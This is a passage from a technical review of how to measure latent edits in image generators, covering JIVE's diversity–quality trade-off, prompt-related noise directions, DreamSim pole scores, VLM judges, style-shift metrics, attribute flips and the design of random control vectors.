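
### Diversity gains and quality costs

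In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 1,632 prompts, using FLUX.1-schnell with four sampling steps. They used the same starting noise for every method. JIVE estimated the top four directions with ten rounds of multiplication, then picked one of them at random for each image and added a perturbation of norm 12 along it. CADS, a competing method, instead adds noise to the prompt's embedding and gradually removes it during sampling.

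The Vendi score in the table estimates how many distinct images a set contains. For 16 images, it runs from 1 if they are all alike to 16 if they have nothing in common.

| Measure | No push | JIVE | CADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, DINOv2 features | 3.23 | 4.40 | 5.08 |
| Vendi score, pixels | 4.79 | 5.53 | 5.20 |
| Average pixel distance between images | 310 | 442 | 338 |
| Match to the prompt (CLIP) | 32.2 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
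| Image quality (CLIP-IQA) | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.679 |
| Predicted human preference (HPSv2) | 29.7 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

JIVE raised the DINOv2 score by 36 percent and the pixel distance by 43 percent. Its images matched the prompt slightly less well, and both quality measures fell by about 9 percent. JIVE moves the noise much farther along the sensitive directions than a change of seed would, which could explain the extra variety and the lower quality.

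The comparison with random directions comes from a smaller test on 553 prompts, with one sampling step and four images per prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that random pushes gave almost none of the diversity gain, but they show this only in a graph, without exact numbers. The one-step result is good evidence that direction matters more than norm, but it doesn't provide a ratio for the 1,632-prompt experiment. By the linear estimate, a random push would need a norm of about 2,400 to move the one-step guess as far as a push of norm 12 along the JᵀJ direction. That is more than nine times the norm of the noise.

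### What pixels and DINOv2 can show about meaning

JIVE's images differ more than those from CADS in their pixels, but less in their DINOv2 features. DINOv2 is better evidence of a change in content because its features respond to objects and their parts as well as to local color. But a higher score could come from a change in either the scientist in a picture or the laboratory behind them.

Even the two pixel measures can disagree. For ten short prompts describing objects, JIVE raised the average pixel distance from 300 to 428 but barely changed the pixel Vendi score, which went from 10.35 to 10.29. Stronger contrast might explain this, since it increases pixel differences without adding new kinds of picture. The DINOv2 score for the same prompts rose from 3.42 to 4.58, so the content probably varied more as well.

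These scores also compare the 16 images with one another, not each pushed image with the unpushed image from the same seed. Zhang and colleagues generated both versions from matched noise, so researchers could compute DreamSim distances for the pairs, but the study doesn't report any.

JIVE seems to mostly preserve what the prompts asked for, suggesting that its extra variety lies mostly in details they left open. The GenEval score measures how well images follow prompts about objects and their arrangement. In the one-step test, the JᵀJ version of JIVE lowered this score only from 0.700 to 0.672, while CADS lowered it to 0.583.

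### Prompt-related directions in FLUX.1-dev

*Determinism of Randomness* comes closer to measuring a change in meaning. It compares the CLIP embeddings of images generated before and after a push, with the same prompt and seed. The push leaves the norm of the noise unchanged:

z′ = R (z + δu) / ‖z + δu‖

Here R is the original norm, u is a unit vector perpendicular to the noise z, and δ is the strength. The recommended strength is 5 to 6. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, FLUX's noise has a norm of about 512, so a strength of 6 rotates it by only 0.7°.

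Most random directions moved the CLIP embedding a little, and a few moved it much farther. In another test, the experimenters tried six random directions at a time on a generator called Z-Image. Within each group, the most effective combination had only about four times the effect of the least effective one. This is consistent with the first result, because six random directions will rarely include one of the few strong ones. Wang and Ponce found that directions in GANs can also seem more similar in effect than they are.

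The targeted direction is the difference between the model's predictions for the starting noise with and without the prompt. On FLUX.1-dev, this direction moved the CLIP embedding 2.1 times as far as 32 random directions of the same size did on average. The ratio was 2.0 on SDXL and 2.5 on SD3.5-M. These are straight-line distances between embeddings of length one, so a ratio of 2.1 corresponds to about 4.5 in cosine distance. For ELROND's edits to a word, the ratio of DreamSim cosine distances was about 3.

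The ratio near 2 and JIVE's 198 measure different things. JIVE searches for the most sensitive direction, while the prompt-related direction only has to be relevant to the prompt. The CLIP comparison also uses finished images, in which even a weak perturbation can change small details and move the embedding.

The study also reports that 98.8 percent of the squared length of FLUX's prompt-related direction lies in a "semantic-sensitive" subspace. The researchers built that subspace from the responses to the 32 random directions and the prompt-related direction itself, then kept the 16 strongest combinations. A direction with twice the average effect would lie mostly in the top 16, so the figure doesn't show that the prompt-related direction lies in a small sensitive part of the whole noise space.

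A larger movement also did not reliably mean a better match to the prompt. Across 48 prompt-seed pairs, the prompt-related direction ranked on average at the 99.5th percentile of random directions for CLIP movement, but at the 53rd for the signed change in how well the image matched the prompt, where chance would give the 50th. In a separate test of 200 prompts, the method raised the match score by 0.31 on average and improved it for 65 percent of prompts. That test compared the push with no push, so it doesn't show that a random push would have done worse.

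### When random directions ruined the picture

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, edited the noisy array x_t at several points during sampling, moving it in directions that most changed the activations at the narrowest point of the U-Net. Edits at the start of sampling changed coarse attributes such as hair length, while edits halfway through changed finer ones such as make-up and wrinkles. Random directions severely distorted the faces.

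The evidence for this distortion is a set of example pictures. Park and colleagues report no image distances and don't state that the random edits had the same norm as the others. The result is also puzzling given their listed step size. The noise for a 256 × 256 color image has a norm of about 443, while the step at the start of sampling has a size of 0.0025. A random step of that size should be invisible, and a thousand such steps would move the noise by at most 2.5.

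One possible explanation is the normalization. The method doesn't simply add γv, where v is the direction and γ the step size. It predicts the clean image with and without the push, rescales the pushed prediction to the original contrast, and converts the difference between the predictions back into a change in x_t. Ignoring the contrast adjustment, the actual change near the start of sampling is about

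Δx ≈ (γv − Δε) / 0.01

where Δε is the change in the model's noise prediction. If Δε is 0.99γv, then Δx equals γv. If Δε is 0.9γv, Δx is ten times as long. Two directions with the same γ can therefore receive edits of very different norms. The normalization was there to prevent damage, and without it the edited pictures became oversaturated.

Park and colleagues may also have drawn their random vector from the U-Net's activations rather than from the noise. Their description of the test doesn't specify which space they used. The full editing procedure converts a direction in the activations into a push to x_t, using only the 25 to 100 or so most sensitive directions. A random vector in the activations would therefore produce a random mixture of sensitive directions, which is a much stronger intervention than a random vector in the noise and could plausibly scramble a face.

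In a follow-up, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) edited x_t only once and found that adding even a well-chosen direction v directly, as x_t + γv, sometimes gave noisy images. They got cleaner results by adding γ[ε(x_t + v) − ε(x_t)], the change v makes to the model's noise prediction, scaled by γ.

### Why a random push can do nothing or ruin the image

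At the very start of sampling, a random push can't lower the average quality of the images if it keeps the norm of the noise the same. Turning a Gaussian noise vector by any angle toward a random perpendicular direction gives another equally typical noise vector. A small turn barely changes the image, and a 90° turn amounts to choosing a new seed. The random controls in *Determinism of Randomness* keep the norm this way. A random push of size 12 in JIVE keeps the norm almost exactly, so it shouldn't lower average quality either.

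Without the rescaling, a large enough push will damage the image. In FLUX.1-schnell, a random push as long as the noise itself would raise the norm from 256 to about 362, far outside the range seen in training. Excessive length may also explain an ablation in *Determinism of Randomness*, where adding the raw prompt difference often damaged the structure of the picture. The paper describes this version as lacking the projection and the rescaling, but at a strength of 6 those two operations have little effect. The projection keeps 99.7 percent of the push's length, and the rescaling shrinks the noise by less than 0.01 percent. If the raw difference was much longer than 6, its length would be a more likely cause of the damage.

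A random push is riskier later in sampling, when the array contains a partly formed picture and a known amount of remaining noise, because the push adds noise beyond that amount. For example, a push of norm 44 to one of the 256 × 256 face images adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry. At the start, when the noise already has a standard deviation of 1, the push raises that standard deviation by only 0.5 percent. Near the end, if the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the push raises it by 41 percent. The model removes roughly the amount of noise scheduled for that step, and the rest can survive as grain or turn into false texture.

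The number of edited steps also matters. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) describes the total response as the sum of each step's effect after the later steps have transformed it. Effects in the same direction reinforce each other, and opposing ones partly cancel. If 50 steps had effects of equal size, the total would be 50 times one step's effect if they were perfectly aligned, but only about seven times if they were independent and random. Adding the same random vector at every step could therefore do much more damage than drawing a new one each time. This may partly explain why large random vectors degraded the images of Haas and colleagues, who edited every step.

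### Damage that looks like change

A similarity metric can give a large distance between a damaged picture and the original even if both show the same thing. Suppose an edit only adds grain to a portrait, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. The mean squared error is 0.0025, about two and a half times the error from replacing the small face in the earlier example. The grain would increase the DreamSim distance too, since DreamSim's distances follow people's ratings of image damage fairly closely.

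Grain also raises diversity scores. If each image in a set gets its own independent grain g, the average squared pixel distance between pairs rises by twice the average of ‖g‖². The theorem behind JIVE similarly shows that adding a random shift with an average of zero to each output increases the expected squared distance between outputs. The increase is the same whether the shift adds a new subject or only noise.

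This can skew a matched random comparison in either direction. In Park and colleagues' face experiment, the distorted random images would probably be farther from the originals than the well-formed edits were. Someone who looked only at the distances might conclude that the discovered directions were weak, even though only those directions produced recognizable changes such as a new hairstyle. A targeted edit that damages the image can also look stronger than it is.

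Image damage may explain part of JIVE's higher scores, since its image-quality score fell from 0.671 to 0.612, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues also used JIVE to turn rough paint strokes into pictures of five kinds of room, with a push of norm 8 on FLUX.1-dev. Diversity rose for all five, and for four of them the images also moved closer to real photographs by KID, a measure similar to FID where lower is better. For conference rooms, KID fell from 35.1 to 25.5. The exception was classrooms, where it rose slightly from 54.0 to 54.9.

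In their comparisons on FLUX.1-schnell and SD3.5-Large-Turbo, Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation and plotted diversity against quality, so readers can compare methods at the same quality. A study of single edits could plot DreamSim distance against quality in the same way. If images from random perturbations have much lower quality scores than images from targeted perturbations of the same norm, part of the random images' distance probably comes from damage to the image.

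## Measuring whether an edit moved the image in the intended direction

A latent edit that makes a portrait look older and one that makes it look younger can both produce images at a DreamSim distance of 0.25 from the original, so the distance doesn't show which way the image changed. To tell the edits apart, we need a reference for the intended change, such as a picture of the same person made older, a written description, a set of example pictures or a classifier for the attribute.

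Comparing edit vectors doesn't settle whether an edit moved the image in the intended direction, because vectors meant to make the same edit can be almost perpendicular. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, compared their vectors for "smile" and "anime" with another method's vectors for the same edits. The cosine similarities were 0.03 and −0.01.

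### Comparing the change with a description

Directional CLIP similarity compares the change in the image with a change in words. *FlowSlider* (2026) defines it as

cos( f(x′) − f(x), g(t′) − g(t) )

where f(x) and f(x′) are the CLIP embeddings of the original and edited images, and g(t) and g(t′) are those of two descriptions, such as "a person" and "an old person". A score of 1 means that the image embedding moved in the same direction as the text embedding, and −1 means the opposite direction. *ByteMorph* (2025) also uses a version that replaces the text difference with f(r) − f(x), where r is a correctly edited reference image.

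This measure ignores how far the image moved, so a barely visible change in exactly the right direction scores 1. *FlowSlider* therefore also reports the DreamSim distance from the original. Unrelated changes lower the score. If an edit moves the embedding by a in the right direction and by 3a at right angles to it, the score is 1/√10, or about 0.32, however large a is. The calculation needs only four embeddings, but it can miss a loss of image quality because, as *MADI* (2025) notes, it takes place entirely in CLIP's semantic space.

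Ekin and Gandelsman edit images by adding a vector to some of a prompt's token embeddings in the FLUX.dev model. They then report the edited image's DreamSim distance from the original and ΔVQA, the rise in a vision-language model's score for how well the image shows the requested attribute.

| Tokens that received the vector | DreamSim distance | ΔVQA |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.06 | 0.15 |
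| Relevant tokens, chosen by a language model | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| All tokens | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The distance in the first row is small mostly because the edit failed. Between the second and third rows, the distance grows by 70 percent but ΔVQA by only 16 percent, so much of the extra movement was probably unrelated to the request. These edits differ in total size, because adding the same vector to more tokens is a larger intervention.

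### The pole score

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used DreamSim to measure whether an edit moved an image in the intended direction. They edited the hidden activations of UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images. Each model generates an image one token at a time, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

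The study covers eight attributes, each with two opposite poles: emotion (sad or happy), age (young or old), cleanness (clean or dirty), chaos (peaceful or chaotic), size (small or large), depth (far or near), placement (left or right) and color (blue or red). For each attribute, Zeng and colleagues computed one direction from 100 pairs of images and another from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy". Each direction is the average difference in activations between the poles, rescaled to length one. While generating images from 20 neutral prompts per attribute, they added the direction to every image token, with positive strengths for one pole and negative strengths for the other.

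For each prompt, an image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, also changed the model's unsteered image toward each pole while keeping the rest of the scene the same. This gave two reference images, R⁺ and R⁻. With d as the DreamSim distance, the pole score of a steered image I is

pole(I) = 100 · d(I, R⁻) / (d(I, R⁺) + d(I, R⁻))

An image identical to R⁺ scores 100, and one identical to R⁻ scores 0. Suppose R⁺ is a happy version of a portrait, R⁻ is a sad one, and the steered portrait is at a distance of 0.20 from R⁺ and 0.30 from R⁻. Its score is 100 × 0.30/(0.20 + 0.30) = 60, which means it is slightly closer to the happy version.

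An image that is 0.70 from both references scores 100 × 0.70/1.40 = 50, even though it might show a different person or be badly damaged. An image that is only 0.10 from both, which could be the original portrait, gets the same score. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that nothing changed, so readers also need the distance from the unsteered image.

The formula can be rewritten to show where the direction comes from. Let e(I), e⁺ and e⁻ be the DreamSim embeddings of the steered image and the two references, each rescaled to length one. Since cosine distance is one minus the dot product,

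pole(I) = 50 + 50 · e(I)·(e⁺ − e⁻) / (d(I, R⁺) + d(I, R⁻))

The numerator measures the image's position along the line from one reference to the other. The denominator grows with any other difference from the references, so unrelated changes pull the score toward 50. If a new background added 0.20 to both distances in the portrait example, the score would fall from 60 to 56, even though the portrait would look just as happy.

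The unsteered image doesn't always score 50 either. If it is 0.10 from the happy reference and 0.20 from the sad one, it scores 67. The useful measure is therefore how much the score changes as the strength increases. In Liquid, the scores for size and depth were above 50 at every strength but didn't change, and Zeng and colleagues rightly don't count this as steering.

UniAR's scores changed the most. With directions computed from images, the score rose for every attribute except left–right placement, which stayed at 50. Age had the strongest response. Directions computed from text gave similar results, except that the score for size didn't rise either. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the scores changed by only a few points. The color score changed the most in both models, and the age score changed mainly with the direction computed from text.

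### Asking a judge about one attribute

The study's main measure is a judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which compares each steered image with the unsteered one on a single named attribute, such as which image shows more happiness. It can choose either image or answer "Tie". Its instructions are to choose an image only if the difference is obvious at a glance, and to ignore image quality. In contrast, Skierś and colleagues used Qwen2-VL to rate variety, and general-purpose similarity judges compare whole images.

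The images appear in random order, and the question names one of the two poles at random. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a tie scores 0. The average over the 20 prompts is the concept rate. Zeng and colleagues summarize the rates at all strengths with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if the judge was right about every image at every strength.

Naming a pole at random is a good safeguard against rewarding damage. A judge that always chose the damaged image would be right only about half the time, so a concept rate well above 0.5 is evidence that the edit moved the image in the intended direction. Lower rates are harder to interpret because ties and wrong answers count the same. Eight correct answers out of twenty give a rate of 0.4 whether the other twelve are ties or wrong. Counting wrong answers as −1 would separate the two cases, giving 0.4 if the other twelve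 are ties and −0.2 if they are wrong.

When Zeng and colleagues steered the middle layers with directions computed from images, the average AUC was 0.83 in UniAR, 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. The next table gives the AUC of the text-derived direction divided by that of the image-derived one, so 1 means the two directions did equally well. A dash means the image-derived direction had an AUC below 0.2, too low for a meaningful ratio.

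| Attribute | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Age | 1.29 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | – | 1.73 |
| Size | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Left–right placement | 0.07 | – | – |
| Color | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

These ratios don't compare edits of equal norm. Zeng and colleagues chose each range of strengths so that the strongest edits broke the images. The maximum strengths for text-derived and image-derived directions were 5 and 1.5 in Emu3.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in Liquid, and 15 and 10 in UniAR. A text-derived direction with a ratio above 1 might therefore do worse than the image-derived one at the same norm.

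To check the judge, Zeng and colleagues had three people answer the same kind of question about each of 320 pairs of outputs. The judge's agreement with the majority was κ = 0.62. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement were one in three, a κ of 0.62 would mean that the judge and the majority agreed on about 75 percent of pairs. That is good enough for comparing averages, but many individual answers will be wrong. Half of the pairs were text outputs, so agreement on images alone could be higher or lower. The 20 image pairs per attribute are too few to tell whether the judge is worse at, say, depth than emotion.

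A separate Gemini check for visible damage suggests that most of the judged changes appeared before the images lost much coherence. At 60 percent of the maximum strength, the concept rate had passed 90 percent of its peak, while image coherence was still about 90 percent of its unsteered level.

### Why the judge and DreamSim disagree

The judge and the pole score disagree most clearly on left–right placement in UniAR. With the image-derived direction, the judge rated the steering moderately successful, but the pole score stayed at 50. DreamSim probably caused the flat score, since mirroring the reference changed the fewest of its rankings in Fu and colleagues' tests. If a flower on the left and the same flower on the right have nearly identical embeddings, e⁺ − e⁻ is close to zero and almost every image scores about 50. Reporting the distance between the two references would reveal this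 problem before any steering. In the other settings, the judge found almost no left–right steering, so the flat scores there could reflect a real failure to steer.

Size is a harder case. In UniAR, the text-derived direction had 73 percent of the image-derived direction's AUC, but its pole score didn't rise. The study's editing instruction for "large" specifies a giant object, several times its normal size, in an otherwise unchanged scene. A steered traffic cone that is clearly larger, but not gigantic, would satisfy the judge but wouldn't look much like that reference.

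The judge gives full credit for any obvious change, while the pole score depends on how much of the whole picture changed. If all 20 portraits gain a modest but clear smile, the concept rate can be 1 even if the average pole score is only a few points above 50.

A successful smile edit may also produce only a small DreamSim distance. Ekin and Gandelsman, who set editing strengths automatically, accepted distances of 0.05 to 0.15 for local edits such as smiles, and 0.15 to 0.30 for changes to the style or the whole scene. Suppose a happy and a sad reference are only 0.05 apart. A steered portrait could be as far along the line between them as the happy reference, yet differ from it in other ways by 0.30. Its distance from the sad reference would then be 0.35, and its pole score would be 100 × 0.35/0.65 = 54. The score would have moved by only four points even though the edit fully succeeded.

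Such unrelated differences are likely in these models even with a fixed seed. Each image token depends on the tokens before it, so one changed token can alter every token after it. DreamSim's sensitivity to color may also explain why color had the largest shifts in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

The pole score and the judge fail in different ways. The judge can give full marks to an edit that makes someone happier but also replaces the room behind them, while the new room will move the pole score closer to 50. The pole score also depends on the image editor. If the editor adds warm light to every happy picture, warm light alone will raise the score. Zeng and colleagues compared only the judge's ratings with people's, so the size of this problem is unknown.

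The pole score also takes less work than the judge when testing many layers and strengths. It needs two edited references for each of the 160 prompts, or 320 per model, which are reused at every layer and strength. The judge has to compare every steered image with its original, which took 3,200 comparisons per model at the middle layers and 22,400 over all the layer settings. For an attribute that DreamSim represents well, the pole score can cover many strengths, and the judge can check a sample of the images.

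### Style shift in SteeringDiffusion

Some attributes, such as an artistic style, are easier to define with examples than with two opposite references. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, trained a small network to change the style of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images by scaling and shifting the U-Net's activations. A single number sets the strength. The added change depends on the activations, so this number isn't a vector norm, but their measures would work for any latent edit:

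content preservation = cos(f(x′), f(x))

style shift = max(0, cos(f(x′), μ) − cos(f(x), μ))

Here f is CLIP's image embedding and μ is the average embedding of a set of target-style pictures that Wu and Summa kept out of training. Content preservation is one minus a cosine distance, so it doesn't show which direction the image moved. Style shift measures whether the image moved toward the target-style pictures.

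Wu and Summa used both measures to compare their method with LoRA, which changes the generator's weights. They chose strengths at which the two methods preserved about the same amount of content in Art Nouveau images.

| Content preservation, SteeringDiffusion | Content preservation, LoRA | Style shift, SteeringDiffusion | Style shift, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
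| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

Comparing methods at the same overall movement is a useful alternative to matching norms, because it shows how much of the intended change each method achieves. SteeringDiffusion's style shift is 33, 41 and 80 percent larger in the three rows. The 80 percent figure slightly overstates the difference, because SteeringDiffusion's images had also moved about 8 percent farther in cosine distance.

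Only a small part of the movement was toward the style examples. For embeddings of length one, a cosine of 0.931 corresponds to a straight-line movement of about 0.37, of which only 0.024 was along μ. Some of the rest may still be stylistic, because an average of many pictures describes a style only crudely.

Style shift can fall while the image keeps moving away from the original. When Wu and Summa increased the strength of a LoRA variant from 1.25 to 1.50, LPIPS distance rose from 0.377 to 0.489, but style shift fell from 0.035 to 0.027. With SteeringDiffusion, style shift rose at every step in all four styles they tested.

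CLIP's content preservation score can stay high even when an image's structure changes a lot. Wu and Summa also tested a method that copies features from a style image into the generation process. At a content preservation of about 0.88, its style shift was close to SteeringDiffusion's (0.022 against 0.025), but its LPIPS distance was 0.40 against 0.14. Style shift can also depend on what the example pictures show, as well as on how the artists drew them. If many of the Art Nouveau examples contain flowers, adding flowers to a room could raise the score.

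The max in the formula also biases the scores of random controls upward, because an edit that moves the image away from the style scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. If random edits produced style shifts with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, replacing the negative values with zero would raise the average to about 0.008, close to LoRA's smallest result in the table. Keeping the negative values would avoid this bias.

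The measures need only CLIP and some example pictures, but training the editing network takes about 250 pictures per style and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Wu and Summa tested only artistic styles. They didn't have people rate the results, so it is unclear how well a given style shift matches what viewers would notice.

### Counting the attributes that changed

A set of attribute classifiers can detect unanticipated changes, but only in the attributes it covers. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a list of attributes into two GANs to study the robustness of image classifiers. They placed an encoder and a decoder in the middle of each GAN. The encoder converts the activations into a concept code, which has a pair of numbers for each attribute representing its presence and absence. The decoder converts the code back into activations, and the remaining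 layers produce the image.

For each attribute i, a classifier Cᵢ uses the concept code to label the attribute as present or absent. If c and c̃ are the codes before and after an edit, the number of flips is the number of attributes for which Cᵢ(c) and Cᵢ(c̃) differ.

Zhang and colleagues either added random noise of limited size to the latent code or edited attributes directly by swapping the two numbers in randomly chosen pairs. They used two GANs, one with 15 attributes that generated birds and one with 18 that generated images from the ten broad classes of the RIVAL-10 dataset. The table shows the effects of latent noise, including how often an ordinary classifier gave the finished image a new label.

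| Limit on the noise | Bird attributes flipped (of 15) | New bird species label (%) | RIVAL-10 attributes flipped (of 18) | New RIVAL-10 class label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6 | 2.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6 | 8.36 | 0.02 |

At the highest noise level in RIVAL-10, nearly half of the attributes flipped, but the class almost never changed, so a measure based only on the class would have missed these flips. However, the attribute classifiers take the concept code as input, not the finished picture, so some flips may have had no visible effect. A tiny change can also flip an attribute that is close to the classifier's threshold, and a large change is not counted if it stays on one side of the threshold.

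For direct edits, swapping five pairs counts as five flips by definition, so the number of flips is not a measurement. The labels of the finished images are more informative. Swapping two bird attributes changed the species label 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for noise that flipped 2.14 attributes on average. The noise probably also changed features of the birds that the 15 attributes don't cover. In RIVAL-10, even ten swaps changed the class only 6.2 percent of the time.

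The noise limits are hard to compare with the norms in other studies. Zhang and colleagues define the limit as the norm of the whole noise vector. If the bird generator uses the usual StyleGAN code of 512 Gaussian numbers, the code's norm is about 23, and adding noise of norm 0.8 would turn it by only about 2°. Such a small change seems unlikely to give 93 percent of the birds a new species label. The limit might instead apply to each number separately, which would allow a much larger noise vector.

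Most of the work in this approach comes before any measurement. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs with labels for 112 attributes, of which Zhang and colleagues used 15, and RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 labeled images. Each generator also needs its own encoder, decoder and attribute classifiers. After that, counting flips takes little computation, and Zhang and colleagues needed only a single consumer graphics card for their experiments.

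The total number of attribute flips doesn't show direction, because adding glasses and removing them both count as one flip. For a targeted edit, it would be better to count additions and removals separately and run the classifiers on the finished images. Suppose a targeted edit adds glasses to 60 of 100 faces without them and flips 1.2 other attributes per face, while a random edit of the same norm adds glasses to 4 and flips 1.1 others. The targeted edit would add glasses 15 times as often, but its total would be only about 1.6 times as large (1.8 flips per face against 1.14).

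## Drawing a fair random comparison

Researchers can choose a random edit of equal norm in several ways. They can sample the vector uniformly from all directions, keep it outside the subspace under test, make it resemble the differences between real embeddings, use a direction for another concept, or use one known to have no effect. A targeted direction may easily change the image more than one of these controls but less than another.

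| Control vector | How to get it | What a larger targeted effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw n independent Gaussian numbers | The generator responds more along this direction than along a typical one |
| Orthogonal | Do the same, then remove the part inside the targeted subspace | The generator responds more inside the subspace than outside it |
| Matched spread | Subtract one real embedding from another | The direction has more effect than ordinary variation among embeddings |
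| Another concept's | Use the same search method on a different concept | The effect depends on the concept as well as on the method |
| Inert | Find a direction to which the output barely responds | The effect is larger than the background noise of the procedure |

In each case, the researcher rescales the vector to match the norm of the targeted edit. Much of the evidence on how these controls differ comes from language models, where researchers add vectors to hidden activations to change the generated text.

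### Isotropic vectors

An isotropic vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Let u be such a vector with length one, and let d be a fixed direction, also with length one. If we choose axes so that d is the first axis, the cosine between u and d is simply u's first entry. The n squared entries of u add up to one, so each of them averages 1/n, and the typical overlap is

root-mean-square of u·d = 1/√n

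For a word's embedding in SDXL, n is 2,048 and the typical overlap is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle of 88.7°. An isotropic edit of norm 10 therefore moves the embedding only about 0.22 along the targeted direction. If the generator responds to few other directions, a targeted edit can very easily score higher than this control.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports large ratios between the effects of concept edits and random edits in language models. It covers 17 concepts, such as deception and urgency, in 29 models. Each concept's direction is the difference between the average activations for texts that express the concept and texts that don't. Removing the activations' component along this direction reduced the separation between the two groups by 66.3 percent on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07 percent. The median ratio between the two reductions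 was 2,552.

Henry warns against treating this ratio as more than descriptive. In n dimensions, a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/n with any fixed direction, so the random effect shrinks as the model gets wider. In Henry's data, doubling the width roughly doubled the ratio. Ratios for latent edits can grow in the same way. A simple linear model predicted a 27-fold ratio for "cat" in SDXL-DMD. It would predict about 53 for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the size that Skierś and colleagues edited in FLUX.1-schnell.

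The two removals also change the activations by different amounts. Removing the component of an activation h along u changes h by |h·u|, which is usually tiny when u is random. Henry's control uses the same operation but doesn't match the size of the change.

Henry gives more weight to a simpler result. The concept direction beat all ten of its random directions in each of 472 concept–model pairs. That count leaves out 21 pairs in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce the separation, so it overstates how reliably the method works. The result is still strong evidence that removing an arbitrary direction doesn't have the same effect.

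A random direction also can't test claims about other choices, such as which layer the direction comes from. Henry expected a concept's direction to work better when taken from the layer where it stops rotating than from the layer where the two groups of texts differ most. It did in 341 of 493 pairs. But the layer where rotation stops is usually deeper in the network, and when compared with other layers of similar depth, it did better only 263 times, about what chance would give.

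Isotropic controls aren't always weak, either. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to stop language models from revealing memorized names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They chose directions with a sparse autoencoder and measured how far each edit lowered the probability of the memorized text. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the chosen directions had only 9 to 37 percent of the effect of isotropic vectors of the same size. Almost any damage to a model makes it less likely to produce an exact phone number. Image distance has a similar weakness because almost any damage to an image increases it.

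### Vectors that match the spread of real embeddings

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. If Σ is their covariance matrix, a vector drawn with the same covariance has an average squared overlap with d of roughly

dᵀΣd / tr(Σ)

which is the share of the embeddings' variance that lies along d. If the "older" direction accounts for 2 percent of the variance, the typical overlap is √0.02, or 0.14, about six times the isotropic figure. Such a vector probably also has more of its length in other directions that the generator uses.

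Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared three sets of vectors by adding them to the activations of a small language model over about two million tokens and recording how much its next-word predictions changed. The first set was isotropic. The second consisted of differences between two artificial activations drawn to match the mean and covariance of real ones, and the third of differences between two real activations. The second and third sets had almost the same effect, and both changed the predictions more than isotropic vectors of the same length.

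The better control changed the interpretation of an earlier result. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and replacing an activation with its reconstruction had changed the predictions far more than adding an isotropic random vector as long as the reconstruction error. Researchers had called these errors pathological. Compared with matched random vectors, the errors had fairly ordinary effects at the layer that Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely, though other layers varied. The directions in the autoencoders' dictionaries all changed the predictions more than isotropic vectors did, but only some kinds of autoencoder produced directions that changed them more than matched vectors did.

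Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in earlier matched controls, which moved each activation x toward another activation x₂. The vector x₂ − x subtracts the activation being edited, which alone makes its effect larger. The control should be the difference between two other activations. To test an edit to the embedding of "cat", we could use the embedding of "lamp" minus that of "river", but not "lamp" minus "cat".

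A diffusion model's starting noise is isotropic, so isotropic vectors already match its spread and it doesn't need a separate matched control.

### Vectors from the same data or search method

If random vectors orthogonal to the subspace found by a search change the image substantially, the search missed directions that the generator responds to. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses both unrestricted random directions and random directions orthogonal to its targeted subspace. Making a random vector orthogonal changes it little when the subspace is small relative to the full space. On average, it removes 12.5 percent of an isotropic vector's squared length for the eight circle directions in the toy model, but only 3.8 percent for the 77 "cat" directions in SDXL-DMD.

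A direction for another concept is usually a stricter control than an isotropic random vector. Lee and colleagues compared each chosen direction with 20 others from the same autoencoder's dictionary, at equal size. At layer 8 of Llama 3.1, the direction chosen for names had far more effect than isotropic vectors, but 14 of the 20 other directions had even more. At layer 16, none of the 20 had nearly as much effect as the chosen one. Both chosen directions would have looked successful if compared only with isotropic vectors.

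We could add directions found for "car" to the embedding of "cat". If they changed the picture as much as the "cat" directions did, the effect wouldn't be specific to cats. It could still be meaningful, because cars and cats both vary in color and viewpoint.

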